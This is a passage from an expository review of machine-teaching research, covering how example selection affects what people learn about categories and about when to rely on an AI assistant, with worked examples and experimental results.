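| Teaching set | Where the 20 examples lie | Predicted error, low capacity | Predicted error, high capacity |
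|---|---|---|---|
| Clump-Far | half near 0.13, half near 0.87 | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread | evenly spaced outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clump-Near | half at 0.435, half at 0.565 | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | anywhere, with some misleading labels | about 33.2% | about 26.2% |

Clump-Far is the best set for the low-capacity learner. The other learner does equally well with the first three sets, because a large γ magnifies even a slight difference in similarity, and any set symmetrical around 0.5 gives the slight advantage to the right label.

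The formula shows why borderline examples cause mistakes even on lines well away from the boundary. A test line at 0.75, for example, is clearly on the long side. After Clump-Near, the long examples are only a little more similar to it than the short ones, and the low-capacity learner answers correctly 71% of the time. After Clump-Far, the short examples are so far away that they add little evidence, and the learner answers correctly about 95% of the time.

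The best clumps also stop short of the two ends of the scale. Moving them farther out would strengthen the evidence about extreme lines but weaken the evidence about lines between the clumps and the boundary, so the best positions balance these two effects.

### Teaching 600 people about lines

Patil and colleagues recruited 600 people online and assigned each at random to one of the four teaching sets. The participants saw 20 lines one at a time, chose a category for each and learned whether they were right. They then sorted the 60 test lines without feedback.

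During training, participants in the Clump-Far group gave the better label 89.9% of the time, compared with 65.2% in the Random group. Their examples were easier, so this difference alone proves little, but they also did better on the test, which was the same for everyone. Zhu later reported test accuracies of 72.5% after the optimal set and 69.8% after random examples, a statistically significant difference.

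Participants who saw only borderline lines did significantly worse than those who saw random ones, as the low-capacity model had predicted. The high-capacity model had predicted the opposite. This is the clearest result against the classical recommendation, because only the random examples included misleading labels. Poor eyesight probably doesn't explain the result, since 97% of participants could tell which of the two borderline lengths was longer when the researchers showed them side by side at the end. During training, participants saw each line alone and at a random place on the screen, so they had to compare lengths from memory.

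The researchers also measured consistency by counting how often a participant put neighbouring test lines into opposite categories. Someone with a fixed boundary would do this once. The Clump-Far and Spread groups were significantly more consistent than the other two. Less consistent participants also tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that a person's boundary moves depending on which memories come to mind, though people who are guessing would also be inconsistent.

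The model predicted the order of the groups better than the size of the benefit. For the low-capacity learner, it predicted almost nine percentage points fewer errors after Clump-Far than after random examples, but people made only 2.7 points fewer. Each person in the Random group saw a different set of lines, so Patil and colleagues could check whether the model predicted who would do well. The correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.27 for the low-capacity version, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. The high-capacity version did almost as well, at 0.20. A designer could use such a model to rule out bad teaching sets, but it is little help in predicting what a particular person will learn.

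Spread did about as well as Clump-Far, so the experiment also doesn't show that Clump-Far is the best set. The model had predicted only a small difference between the two. Spread combines clear lines with some close to the boundary, so borderline examples seem to do little harm when they are part of a wider range.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called random examples a weak baseline and noted that the researchers had tried only one pattern of overlap between the categories. Another objected that the search could only produce idealised sets, because the researchers had required every training label to match its side of the boundary. Patil and colleagues replied that they had not fixed the examples' distance from the boundary, and that the calculation had produced this part of the idealisation. The comparison of Clump-Far with Clump-Near supports them, because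 both sets have clean labels and differ only in position. The comparison with the Random group doesn't separate the effect of clean labels from the effect of position.

### When several features matter

Lines let researchers isolate the effect of distance from the boundary, but real cases rarely vary in only one way. Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, used drawings of mushrooms that varied in the width and height of the stem and cap. A hidden formula combined these measurements to determine whether each mushroom was safe or poisonous, and each task had a new formula.

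In a pilot with three features, 13 people classified 53.6% of test mushrooms correctly after training on the examples closest to the boundary, barely better than guessing, compared with 71.7% after training on random examples. Participants also found the borderline examples frustrating and confusing. When cases vary along a single line, the boundary is a point, and two borderline cases are enough to enclose it. With three features the boundary is a plane, so a borderline pair locates only one spot on it, and the learner has to work out how the plane tilts from differences that are hard to see.

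The main study used four features, with 30 training examples and 20 test mushrooms per task. Of 90 people who signed up, 54 finished. Each of them learned one task from random examples and another with one of four kinds of help. The help consisted of up to three parts:

- a coloured square that showed how difficult each example was, based on its distance from the boundary
- an easy-to-hard order, in which the hardest examples could appear only from the 20th onwards
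- a "coverage model", which used the learner's right and wrong answers to estimate what they had mastered and then favoured examples from elsewhere

| Help | People | Change in accuracy from random examples | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty indicator | 13 | −9 points | 0.12 |
| Coverage model | 14 | −5 points | 0.43 |
| Indicator and easy-to-hard order | 16 | +8 points | 0.08 |
| Indicator, easy-to-hard order and coverage model | 11 | +12 points | 0.007 |

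The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. The full combination raised accuracy from 61% to 73%, a gain that would remain significant after correcting for the four methods tested. The evidence for the easy-to-hard order with the indicator alone is weaker, as Basu and Christensen acknowledge. They also never tested that order without the indicator, and the indicator may have held people back.

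Used alone, the coverage model failed because it kept choosing difficult mushrooms, and people who trained with it did worse even on the easiest test items. Combined with the easy-to-hard order, it could choose examples of what people hadn't learned without starting them on the hardest cases. Picking examples from a user's mistakes is risky for the same reason, since the mistakes will often lie near the boundary and more examples from there may add to the confusion.

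Limited memory probably explains less here than it does for the lines. Earlier mushrooms stayed on screen in two columns, safe and poisonous, even during the test. Participants could have looked back at all 30, but they still did better with a gradual sequence. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning early what the features are and how they combine, which is closer to Khan and colleagues' explanation.

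Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, tested the use of clear examples to teach people to classify real images. One group learned to tell normal from tumorous mammograms using only images that people in an earlier study had found relatively unambiguous. The other group trained on a representative range. The group trained on clear images was more accurate across a range of test images, including kinds it had not seen in training, but it had difficulty with images that were very unlike the training cases.

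### Showing an AI's borderline failures

Product teams often collect an AI's most surprising failures, such as a photo that looks almost exactly like ones it handles well. These results suggest that such cases make a poor first lesson for new users, who may blame the failure on the wrong feature or later confuse it with a similar success. It would be safer to start with a clear success and a clear failure, then add closer cases once users know what to look at. A fairly close pair of matched photos should also work early on if users can see the difference and don't have to remember it.

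Clear cases alone don't show where between them the boundary lies. In the exemplar model, equal numbers of successes at one point and failures at another put the boundary halfway between the two points. That was correct for the lines, whose true boundary was in the middle of the scale. But suppose an assistant is reliable up to blur 0.9. Successes at 0.1 and failures at 1.0 would put the learner's boundary at 0.55, and the learner would overrule a reliable assistant on more than a third of all photos. If similarity faded at the rate in the fit by Patil and colleagues, the teacher would have to show about eight successes for every failure to move the boundary to 0.9 without changing the positions. The teacher could instead show successes at 0.8, which are harder to tell from the failures. Boundaries far from the middle are likely to be common, since designers rarely release an assistant that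 fails on half of its cases.

How much borderline cases matter also depends on how suddenly the AI gets worse. Near the boundary in the line experiment, either label was nearly as likely to be correct, so mistakes there barely lowered accuracy. The same is true of mistakes about when to rely on an AI if its advantage over the person shrinks gradually, because the two are about equally accurate around the cut-off. If the AI goes from almost perfect to right only half the time within a narrow range, a user who knows only roughly where the boundary is will lose much more accuracy, and the lesson has to include cases close to the drop.

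Participants in all of these experiments learned to sort objects rather than learning about an AI, and most had no previous opinion about the categories. When Mozannar and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea of remembered examples to reliance on an AI, their learner model had to include the user's prior rule for when to rely on it.

Single scales also don't account for an assistant with several separate weaknesses. It may fail on blurred photos, photos of tunnels and photos of traffic lights that hang sideways. A very blurred photo clearly illustrates the first weakness but not the other two, and no single scale runs from the assistant's easiest case to its hardest. The teacher therefore has to choose which weaknesses deserve an example before choosing how close to the boundary each example should be.

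## Learners who guess and switch: teaching image categories

Choosing which of an assistant's weaknesses to show people is much like choosing photos to teach them to recognise a bird. The red-cockaded woodpecker differs from its relatives in its breast, belly, crown and bill. A beginner may rely on any of these features, including ones that identify the bird poorly, so the teacher has to find photos that show beginners when they have picked a poor one.

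In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) studied this problem for crowdsourcing, where many people label images online for small payments. Experts label a small pool of images, and a program picks some of them to teach the workers, who then label the rest.

### One rule at a time

In their model, the learner holds one rule at a time, starting with one picked at random. She keeps each rule until it gives the wrong answer for a photo, then draws a new one, favouring rules that fit the photos so far. Goldman and Kearns's learner, by contrast, considers every consistent rule at once.

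The chance that she draws rule h is proportional to

P₀(h) × the product of 1/(1 + e^(αm)) over all photos that h gets wrong

Here P₀(h) is the chance that she starts with h, and m measures how confidently the rule gives its wrong answer. The noise parameter α controls how much a mistake counts against a rule. Any mistake at least halves a rule's weight, and if α is infinite, a single mistake eliminates the rule, as in the classical theory.

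Suppose a made-up learner considers three rules for recognising a red-cockaded woodpecker. The breast rule, which is correct, requires a patterned breast. The crown rule requires a crown that isn't red, and the bill rule requires a bill as long as the head. She is equally likely to start with any of them. Let α be 2, the value Singla and colleagues used for teaching people, and let m be 1 for every wrong answer. Each mistake then multiplies a rule's weight by 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12.

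The first photo shows a different species, a downy woodpecker with a plain breast, a black crown and a short bill, and only the crown rule gets it wrong. The second shows a red-bellied woodpecker with a plain breast, a red crown and a long bill, and only the bill rule gets that one wrong.

| | Breast rule (correct) | Crown rule | Bill rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds it at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
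| Would draw it after photo 1 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Holds it after photo 1 | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Would draw it after photo 2 | 81% | 10% | 10% |
| Holds it after photo 2 | 89% | 7% | 5% |

A learner redraws after the first photo only if she started with the crown rule, as a third of learners do. Of that third, 47% move to the breast rule, which raises its share from 33% to 49%. After the second photo, some learners who give up the bill rule go back to the crown rule, although they have seen it fail. The same two photos would be a complete teaching set for a classical learner.

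The model also supports starting with clear cases, for a reason that does not depend on irrelevant features or on the exemplar model. A wrong rule that misclassifies a photo far from its boundary (m = 3) keeps 0.2% of its weight, while one that misclassifies a photo close to its boundary (m = 0.1) keeps 45%.

### Choosing photos one by one

The aim is to find the fewest photos that bring the learner's expected error below a given limit. Singla and colleagues prove that this is as hard as minimum set cover, so their program STRICT builds the set greedily. It scores each wrong rule by multiplying the rule's current weight by the share of the pool that the rule gets wrong. At each step, it adds the photo that lowers the total score the most.

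If the crown rule is wrong on 20% of the pool and the bill rule on 40%, a photo that contradicts the bill rule lowers the total by 0.117 and one that contradicts the crown rule lowers it by 0.059. A photo of a downy woodpecker with a black crown and an unusually long bill contradicts both rules and lowers the total by 0.176, so the program would show it first.

The method guarantees a limit on how many photos the program needs. Let p be the chance that the learner starts with the correct rule and ε the error the teacher will accept. The program needs at most k · ln(1/(pε)) photos, where k is the number that the best possible teacher would need to reach the much stricter error pε/2. With 339 equally likely rules and an accepted error of 10%, the logarithm is about 8, so the program needs at most about eight times as many photos as the best possible teacher would need to get the error down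 to 0.015%. This guarantee rules out disastrous choices but gives little indication of how good a short lesson will be.

The proof also treats the learner's chance of holding a rule as equal to her chance of drawing it. For someone who switches only after a mistake, the two chances differ unless α is infinite, as with the 89% and 81% in the table. Strictly, the guarantee covers only a learner who redraws after every photo.

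### Tests on 1,600 online workers

To use the method on people, the teacher needs a list of the rules they might hold. Singla and colleagues built this list differently for each of three tasks.

The first task used drawings of two invented insect species that differed in the size and colour of the head relative to the body. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and each rule either used both features as evidence for or against a species or ignored one of them. For the second task, telling butterflies from moths, they asked 60 workers to label 160 photos and inferred the line each worker seemed to draw between the two groups. The list of rules consisted of 15 of these lines plus the correct one. For the woodpeckers, they started with 312 features that crowd workers had marked on the photos, kept the 13 that varied most between species, and listed every simple rule that used one or two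 of them. Adding the correct rule, which used three features, brought the total to 339 rules.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, labelled the teaching images one at a time and saw the right answer after each. They then labelled new images without feedback. The researchers compared STRICT with no teaching, with random images and with a greedy version of the classical method, and varied the number of teaching images between groups.

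| Task | Workers | Test images | STRICT v. no teaching | STRICT v. random | STRICT v. classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insects | 780 | 10 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | 10 | p = 0.01 | – | – |
| Woodpeckers | 520 | 16 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.07 | p = 0.002 |

Teaching clearly helped, and workers did better the more images chosen by STRICT they had seen. The evidence that STRICT's images teach better than random ones is much weaker. Singla and colleagues compared the two by pairing the average scores of groups that had seen the same number of images, so the p-values are based on only a few pairs of averages, even though hundreds of workers took part.

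The woodpecker task gives better evidence against the classical model of the learner. The classical method started with difficult images because it assumes that learners drop a rule after one contradiction. Once its model wrongly predicted that the worker knew the rule, it picked images at random. STRICT started with easy images and moved on to harder ones without any explicit instruction. In simulations, teaching with a guessed α anywhere between 1 and 5 worked as well as using the learner's true value, which suggests that allowing for some noise matters more than measuring it exactly.

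### Adapting to the learner's answers

STRICT fixes its sequence in advance, so a worker who gets every photo wrong sees the same lesson as one who gets them all right. The program in *Becoming the Expert* (Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow, 2015) adapts the lesson to each person. It treats the learner as a black box, with no list of rules they might be following, and assumes only that a person will probably give similar images the same label. From the answers so far, it predicts how the person would label every other image. It then shows the image that would most reduce the predicted mistakes on the rest if the person labeled it correctly.

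They tested this on handwritten Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed animals and leaves, with three to five classes in each set. Participants saw three teaching images per class and then ten test images per class. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the classes or answered too quickly, which left 25 to 35 people for each combination of image set and method.

| How the program chose teaching images | Average test score |
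|---|---|
| Adapting to the person's answers | 73% |
| At random | 67% |
| The image the person seemed most likely to get wrong | 66% |
| The same method as the first, with the order fixed in advance | 64% |
| The most typical image of each class, repeated | 58% |

The fixed version used the same calculation but assumed that the person would answer every image correctly. It scored nine points lower than the adaptive version and fell below random choice. This suggests that the adaptive version's gain came from adapting to the person's answers, and that the selection formula alone was of little use.

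The last row shows a limit to teaching with clear cases. People who saw only typical images scored well during training because the same images kept coming back, but they then failed to recognise less typical ones. Always choosing the image a person was most likely to get wrong had the opposite problem, because it selected odd images that represented few others.

On the leaves, the adaptive method only tied for second. Each class was a genus of several species that looked different, but participants tended to assume that a class had one typical look and often focused on a single species. Someone learning that an assistant fails on "unusual road signs" could make the same mistake after seeing one faded sign, and overlook signs that are bent or partly hidden.

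### Showing where to look

Learners who see only the correct label can tell that their answer was wrong, but not which part of the image they should have used to identify the class. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) added a heat map that highlights the parts of an image that a neural network used to recognise the class, such as the white spots on the wings of a queen butterfly.

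The program EXPLAIN models a learner who switches rules, as STRICT does, but it also favours images that have a clear heat map and resemble others in their class. It favours typical images because STRICT tended to pick outliers. The list of 100 rules came from a neural network's measure of which images are alike. About 40 online workers per condition saw 20 teaching images and then labelled 20 test images.

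| Images | Random | Random with heat maps | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retina scans (healthy or one of two conditions) | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

EXPLAIN did best on two of the three sets, but its lead on the butterflies means little, because chance can easily produce a two-point difference when 40 people answer 20 questions each. The retina scan results are more convincing because carefully chosen images helped both with and without heat maps.

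The explanations were more dependable than the image selection. Heat maps on random images raised the average in all three sets, by 2, 12 and 12 points. Choosing the images with the EXPLAIN model added 1 point for the butterflies and 10 for the retina scans, but subtracted 13 for the Chinese characters.

Mac Aodha and colleagues traced the failure partly to the fourth image. It showed the same character as the third, "grass", but in very different handwriting, and most people got it wrong. They may never have recovered, since they also did poorly on that character in the test. Everyone in the EXPLAIN group saw this image at the same point, while each person in the random groups got a different sequence. One bad image can therefore spoil the result for a whole group of 40, and a good result may be partly due to a lucky sequence.

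The researchers suspected that the network's measure of similarity didn't match people's judgments. They asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance, built a new list of rules from the answers, and judged by hand which heat maps were clear. With these changes, EXPLAIN rose from 46.4% to 65.4%, the best result for the characters.

The new list of rules may not have caused the improvement. STRICT, which doesn't use heat maps, gained only about one point from the list, so much of the improvement may have come from the hand-made judgements. The researchers also made the repair after seeing the failure, so it would need testing on new images.

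### Learners who forget

The learner in STRICT holds only one rule at a time, but when she draws another, she weighs every photo she has seen, however long ago. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) criticises both Singla and colleagues and Johns and colleagues for ignoring the way memories fade, and proposes a teacher for workers whose memory of the examples decays.

Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, dealt with forgetting in a simpler kind of task, learning names from flashcards. The teacher decides which card to show next and how often to repeat it. The model gives each name its own forgetting curve:

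chance of recall = 2^(−t/H), with half-life H = 2^(a·right + b·wrong + c)

Here t is the number of steps since the learner last saw the card, and "right" and "wrong" count the learner's past answers to it. For difficult names, the researchers set a to 3, b to 1.5 and c to 0. After one correct answer, the half-life is 2³ = 8 steps, so the chance of recall falls to 92% at the next step and to 50% after eight. A second correct answer would extend the half-life to 64 steps. If the first answer is wrong instead, the half-life is less than three steps.

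At each step, the greedy teacher shows the card that most raises average recall over the whole session. It may skip a nearly forgotten name if showing another card would raise that average more. The researchers compared it with three other teachers, which always showed the card the learner was least likely to remember, went through the cards in a fixed cycle, or chose cards at random. Participants had 40 steps, in a session of about 25 minutes, to learn 15 German words or 15 animal species.

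| Schedule | Gain, German words (80 people) | Gain, animal species (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Least likely to be remembered | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Fixed cycle | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The gain is the improvement in quiz score from before the session to after it. Most of the advantage for animals came from rare species such as the olinguito, since many people already knew the common ones. The differences for animals were all statistically significant, but for German words the greedy schedule's lead over the least-remembered-card schedule was not (p = 0.065). These tests overstate the certainty because they treat each person's 15 answers as if 15 different people had given them.

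Hunziker and colleagues chose the values of a, b and c in advance rather than measuring anyone's memory, and for the German words they used the same values for every word and person. Simulations had shown that this compromise would work for both easy and hard items. The schedule can therefore be useful even if the forgetting curves are wrong for most people. The quiz came at the end of a single session, so it didn't test what people would remember a week later.

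Users have to remember each of an assistant's separate weaknesses, as they would the words in a vocabulary list. If there are many, repeating the ones they find hard to remember may help more than finding a better example of each.

Wang and Sun (2021), in *Teaching Active Human Learners*, also point out that real learners can go back to an old example when they feel unsure, instead of waiting for the next one. In their experiments with crowd workers, a teaching method that allowed for this outperformed existing methods.

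### Do these models underrate people?

Wang, Nagrecha and Vasconcelos (2021) argue in *Gradient-Based Algorithms for Machine Teaching* that people usually learn at least as well as machines from a handful of examples, and that paid workers have a reason to try hard. They reject the assumption that people choose from a short list of rules or learn poorly from examples.

Their alternative is an optimal learner, which adopts the rule that best fits everything shown so far after each new batch of images. This learner always reaches the right rule eventually, so the teacher can only help it get there faster. Their program, MaxGrad, adds the images that the current rule gets most wrong. With the penalty they use, an image has a priority of e², or 7.4, if the learner gets it wrong by a margin of 1, and 0.14 if the learner gets it right by the same margin.

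In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition*, Wang and Vasconcelos report results for online workers who learned the five butterfly species that Mac Aodha and colleagues had used. On average across the species, workers labelled about 62% of images correctly after random teaching and 82% after MaxGrad. Workers taught by three programs based on other learner models scored in between. These results suggest that good teaching does not require a weak learner model.

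MaxGrad's 82% is also well above EXPLAIN's 68%, but the figures come from separate experiments with different workers. People taught by MaxGrad still labelled 31% of viceroy butterflies as monarchs or queens, which look very similar to viceroys. An optimal learner could also make such mistakes after a short lesson, so the mistakes aren't conclusive.

There is little direct evidence that people learn optimally. Some of the studies that Wang and colleagues cite for people's strong learning ability are about foreign languages or staff training as a business advantage, and have little bearing on sorting images. In the line experiment by Patil and colleagues, people did worst after borderline examples, which is hard to reconcile with a learner who makes the best use of every example. But people may learn quickly which features matter and still be poor at comparing cases from memory.

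Wang and colleagues make a stronger point about how earlier programs measured similarity. Mac Aodha and colleagues, for example, used a network already trained on the categories they wanted to teach. That network had learned to group the images by their correct labels, so a simulated learner using it would compare the images almost as an expert does. Wang and colleagues used a network trained on everyday objects, reasoning that a beginner knows ordinary things but not the new categories. This is more plausible, though still a guess about what beginners notice.

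### Good lessons from wrong models

STRICT assumes that learners switch rules at random and may return to one that has failed, while MaxGrad assumes that they always find the best-fitting rule. The two models can't both be true of the same people, yet each has produced lessons that worked better than randomly chosen images in at least one experiment. The success of a lesson is therefore weak evidence that the learner model behind it is correct. The model may be right about one thing, such as the value of typical images, but wrong about how people use them.

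The switching model predicts that a learner who has just answered correctly keeps her rule, so her answers to other images shouldn't change. Test scores at the end of a lesson can't show whether this is true, but researchers could test it directly. They could ask her to label an image without telling her the answer, show her another that she gets right, and then repeat the first. If people often change their answer, either they don't hold one rule at a time or they don't wait for a mistake before switching.

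For a designer who only needs a lesson that works, where the list of rules comes from may matter more than how people switch between them. The method from the butterfly and moth task could carry over to AI systems. The designer would ask some users to decide, case by case, whether to rely on the assistant, then infer the rules behind their choices and pick examples that contradict the wrong rules.

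## Choosing an AI's successes and failures for a learner who compares cases

The programs that taught people about butterflies and woodpeckers needed a list of the rules that learners might hold. Someone learning when to rely on an AI could hold rules about a question's topic, length, wording or anything else, and a designer may be unable to list them all. The method that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2021 needs no such list. It models a learner who remembers a handful of cases, each with a decision about whose answer to use, and applies that decision to new cases that look similar enough.

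A program could also decide whether the person or the AI answers each case, an approach known as learning to defer. Mozannar and colleagues give several reasons for teaching the person instead. In high-stakes work, the law may require a human to make the final decision. People may know things that the AI can't observe, and their accuracy may change, for example when a hospital has far more patients than usual. One AI can also serve many experts if each learns to use it in a way that suits their abilities.

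### The best decision on a single case

The person and the AI may have different information about the same case. For example, a doctor may have talked to the patient, while the AI has only the scan. The AI may send the person a message, such as its answer, an explanation or a confidence score. The person then either uses the AI's answer or gives their own.

A loss function measures how bad an answer is. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so the expected loss is just the chance of an error. The best reliance decision compares the two expected losses:

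rely on the AI if E[person's loss] ≥ E[AI's loss]; otherwise use your own answer

The only information the teacher needs about the person is an estimate of how often they are wrong on each kind of case, not their actual answers. A designer may be able to get this estimate from records of past work.

A wrong reliance decision increases the expected loss by the difference between the AI's expected loss and the person's. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time on some kind of case and the person 22%, overruling the AI adds only two percentage points of error. If the person is wrong 70% of the time, it adds 50. A good lesson therefore concentrates on cases where the two losses are far apart and the person's prior reliance rule would lead them to the wrong choice.

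### What the learner does with a remembered case

The learner follows her prior reliance rule until she has seen an example that is similar enough to the new case. Each example has a radius, which marks how far its lesson reaches. If one or more examples reach the new case, they vote:

support for relying = (total similarity of the "rely" examples that reach the case) / (total similarity of all examples that reach it)

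She relies on the AI if the support is above 50%. Suppose three examples reach a new photo. One has the verdict "use your own answer" and a similarity of 0.8, and two have the verdict "rely", with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. The support for relying is 0.9/1.7, or 53%, so she relies on the AI because the two weaker similarities add up to slightly more than the stronger one.

Mozannar and colleagues cite research on memory, including that of Giguère and Love, as evidence that people decide by recalling similar experiences. In their model, unlike the exemplar model of Patil and colleagues, an example has no effect beyond its radius, where the learner keeps using the prior rule. A bad failure in a tunnel therefore doesn't change this learner's trust in the AI on open roads, though it might change a real person's.

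To choose examples for her, the teacher needs her error rates, her prior rule and her sense of which cases are alike. A designer can learn the prior rule by testing people before the lesson, or guess that they rely on the AI whenever their own chance of error is above some level. For similarity, Mozannar and colleagues use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts or images so that similar ones end up close together. Mac Aodha and colleagues' trouble with Chinese characters shows that such a measure can differ from the similarity people see.

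### Choosing the case and the region together

A made-up pool of eight road photos shows how the selection works. Photos A to D show open roads, E to G show tunnels, and H shows a street at night. Each photo has a position on a line, and photos close together look alike to the user. Her prior rule is to use the assistant's answer whenever her own chance of error is above 30%.

| Photo | Position | Her error | Assistant's error | Prior decision | Best decision | Extra error from the prior rule |
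|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 5% | own | rely | 15 |
| B | 2 | 20% | 5% | own | rely | 15 |
| C | 3 | 20% | 25% | own | own | 0 |
| D | 4 | 25% | 5% | own | rely | 20 |
| E | 6 | 40% | 75% | rely | own | 35 |
| F | 7 | 40% | 85% | rely | own | 45 |
| G | 8 | 35% | 65% | rely | own | 30 |
| H | 10 | 50% | 10% | rely | rely | 0 |

With her prior rule, the average error is 40%, and the best decisions would bring it down to 20%. She is right to feel unsure in tunnels, but the assistant is even worse there.

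The selection program starts with no examples. At each step, it tries every photo with every possible radius and adds the combination that lowers the learner's total loss the most. In the strict version, every case within the radius must have the same best decision as the example at the centre.

The nearest photos to F with a different best decision are D and H, both three steps away, so F's region can include E and G. Teaching "use your own answer" on F corrects all three tunnel photos and removes 110 points of extra error. A region around E would remove only 80 points, because D and G are equally far from E and the region must include both or neither. The program therefore picks F. It then picks A, whose region includes B but not C, and then D, whose region includes no other photos. The average error falls to 26.25% after the first example, 22.5% after the second and 20% after the third.

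Because of photo C, the program has to use two examples on open roads, although C hardly matters. A looser version of the program requires only that a minimum share α of the cases in a region agree with the example. If α is 0.75 or lower, a single example at B can cover A to D. The learner will then wrongly rely on the assistant for C, but that adds only five points of error, and two examples bring the average error to 20.6%. However, people find a region with exceptions harder to understand.

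The learner can't see the radius the program used. If she applied the lesson on F to photos three steps away, she would start overruling the assistant on H, and her error there would rise from 10% to 50%. To prevent this, the teacher also shows her the least similar case inside the region and a case just outside it with the opposite verdict. For F, these could be G and H. This pair resembles the borderline pairs of classical teaching, but it comes after an example that has already introduced the region.

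### How far greedy selection can fall short

Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the program's m examples can be than the best possible m:

L(Dₘ) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(D*) + (1/e) · L(∅)

Here L(Dₘ) is the learner's loss after the program's examples, L(D*) is her loss after the best set of the same size, and L(∅) is her loss under the prior rule alone. Since 1/e is about 0.37, the program achieves at least 63% of the best set's improvement. For three examples from the pool of eight photos, her loss can be at most 0.63 × 20% + 0.37 × 40%, or 27.4%. The program's examples reduced it to 20%.

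The proof requires the strict version, with α equal to 1, where overlapping regions always give the same decision for the cases they share, because each of those cases has only one best decision. A new example can't undo an earlier one, and it helps only with cases that no earlier region covers, so its value never increases as the lesson grows. This property is called submodularity, and when it holds, a general theorem limits how far greedy selection can fall short of the best possible lesson. In the looser version, a new example can make a correct decision wrong, so the guarantee may fail.

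Even in the strict version, the guarantee applies only to the cases in the pool and to a learner who adopts exactly the radius the teacher planned. The guarantee is also weak when the prior rule is very bad, because the limit on loss still includes 37% of the prior rule's loss.

Searching directly for the best set is unlikely to be practical for a large pool. Mozannar and colleagues prove that a more general version of their problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as the set cover problem that Goldman and Kearns encountered.

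### Simulated learners and the cost of wrong assumptions

Before teaching people, Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on simulated learners whose behavior matched the model's assumptions. They sorted reading passages into 15 topics and gave both the AI and the simulated person a random error rate on each topic. They chose settings where the person's prior reliance rule was poor, because teaching can help most there. They then measured how far the learner's accuracy fell below that of the best reliance rule.

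Their method beat four others in these simulations. One picked examples at random, one picked examples that represented the whole pool, and one used LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced a model's answer. The fourth chose the examples that would best help a learner predict the AI's errors, but it ignored the person's own accuracy, so it could teach her to rely on her own answer on topics where she is even worse than the AI. The lead was wide with the strict version and smaller with the looser one, where learners needed fewer examples. Some advantage was to be expected, because only this method chose its examples for the kind of learner that took the test.

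A more useful set of simulations gave the teacher wrong or incomplete information. Each learner saw 30 examples from the looser version, for which the guarantee may not hold. The last column, calculated from the published gaps, shows the share of the untaught learner's gap that teaching removed.

| What the teacher knew | Gap to the best rule (points) | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.4 | 62% |
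| Everything except the prior reliance rule | 6.9 | 59% |
| Everything, but the learner's radius was off by a random amount | 9.7 | 42% |
| Everything except the person's skill | 13.5 | 19% |
| Neither the prior rule nor the skill, with a random radius error | 15.1 | 10% |
| No teaching | 16.7 | – |

A person who never used the AI was 19.8 points below the best rule.

Results were only half a point worse when the teacher did not know the learner's prior rule. The verdicts were still right, so at worst the teacher wasted examples on cases the learner already got right. With 30 examples there was room for some waste, but a lesson of three or four might suffer more.

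Not knowing the person's skill did far more damage, because the verdicts depend on that skill. The teacher in effect guessed at random, with even odds, whether the person would get each case right, and so taught many wrong verdicts. The results also varied a great deal (13.5 ± 5.1 points), so teaching may sometimes not have helped.

However, the teacher needed only a rough estimate of the person's skill. The estimated error rate on each topic could be off by up to 0.25 without noticeably reducing the learner's accuracy. A designer who thinks users get 40% of chemistry questions wrong, when they actually get 20% wrong, may still teach them well. A short test of users' own ability could therefore be more useful than a careful study of their habits with the AI.

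In all these conditions, the learner used the same similarity measure as the teacher and learned by local votes. The table therefore shows what happens when the teacher's model is right but some of its numbers are wrong, which is a milder problem than having the wrong model.

A simulation with photos shows that a very simple situation needs little teaching. The AI was an image classifier, and the simulated person was perfect on six kinds of object and guessed at random on the other four. She started with a rule of ignoring the AI whenever its confidence was below 50%, although her own ability depended only on the kind of object. Four examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

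### A test with 150 online workers

For the experiment with people, Mozannar and colleagues used HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, such as which of two groups of plants is native to more continents. Readers have to combine facts from two paragraphs to answer them. The researchers deleted a supporting sentence from each passage, but never the one with the answer, to give people more reason to use the AI.

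The researchers first considered teaching people about a real model, SAE-large, which was one of the best on these questions at the time. Its errors formed only a few small regions, so they instead simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. This made the lessons easy to check. It also made the best decision nearly the same for everyone, because nobody gains by overruling an AI that is always right or following one that is always wrong. The program could therefore choose the nine teaching examples without knowing how skilled participants were or what rules they started with.

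The researchers assigned 50 people to each of three groups. People in the first group answered each of the nine questions, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw the contrasting pair and ten words typical of the region, such as "genus", "shrubs" and "flowering". Finally, they wrote down a lesson in their own words.

The second group learned from examples that LIME had selected. They solved nine, writing a lesson for each, and looked at nine more with the influential words highlighted. They saw no contrasting pairs and no lists of typical words. The third group received no teaching.

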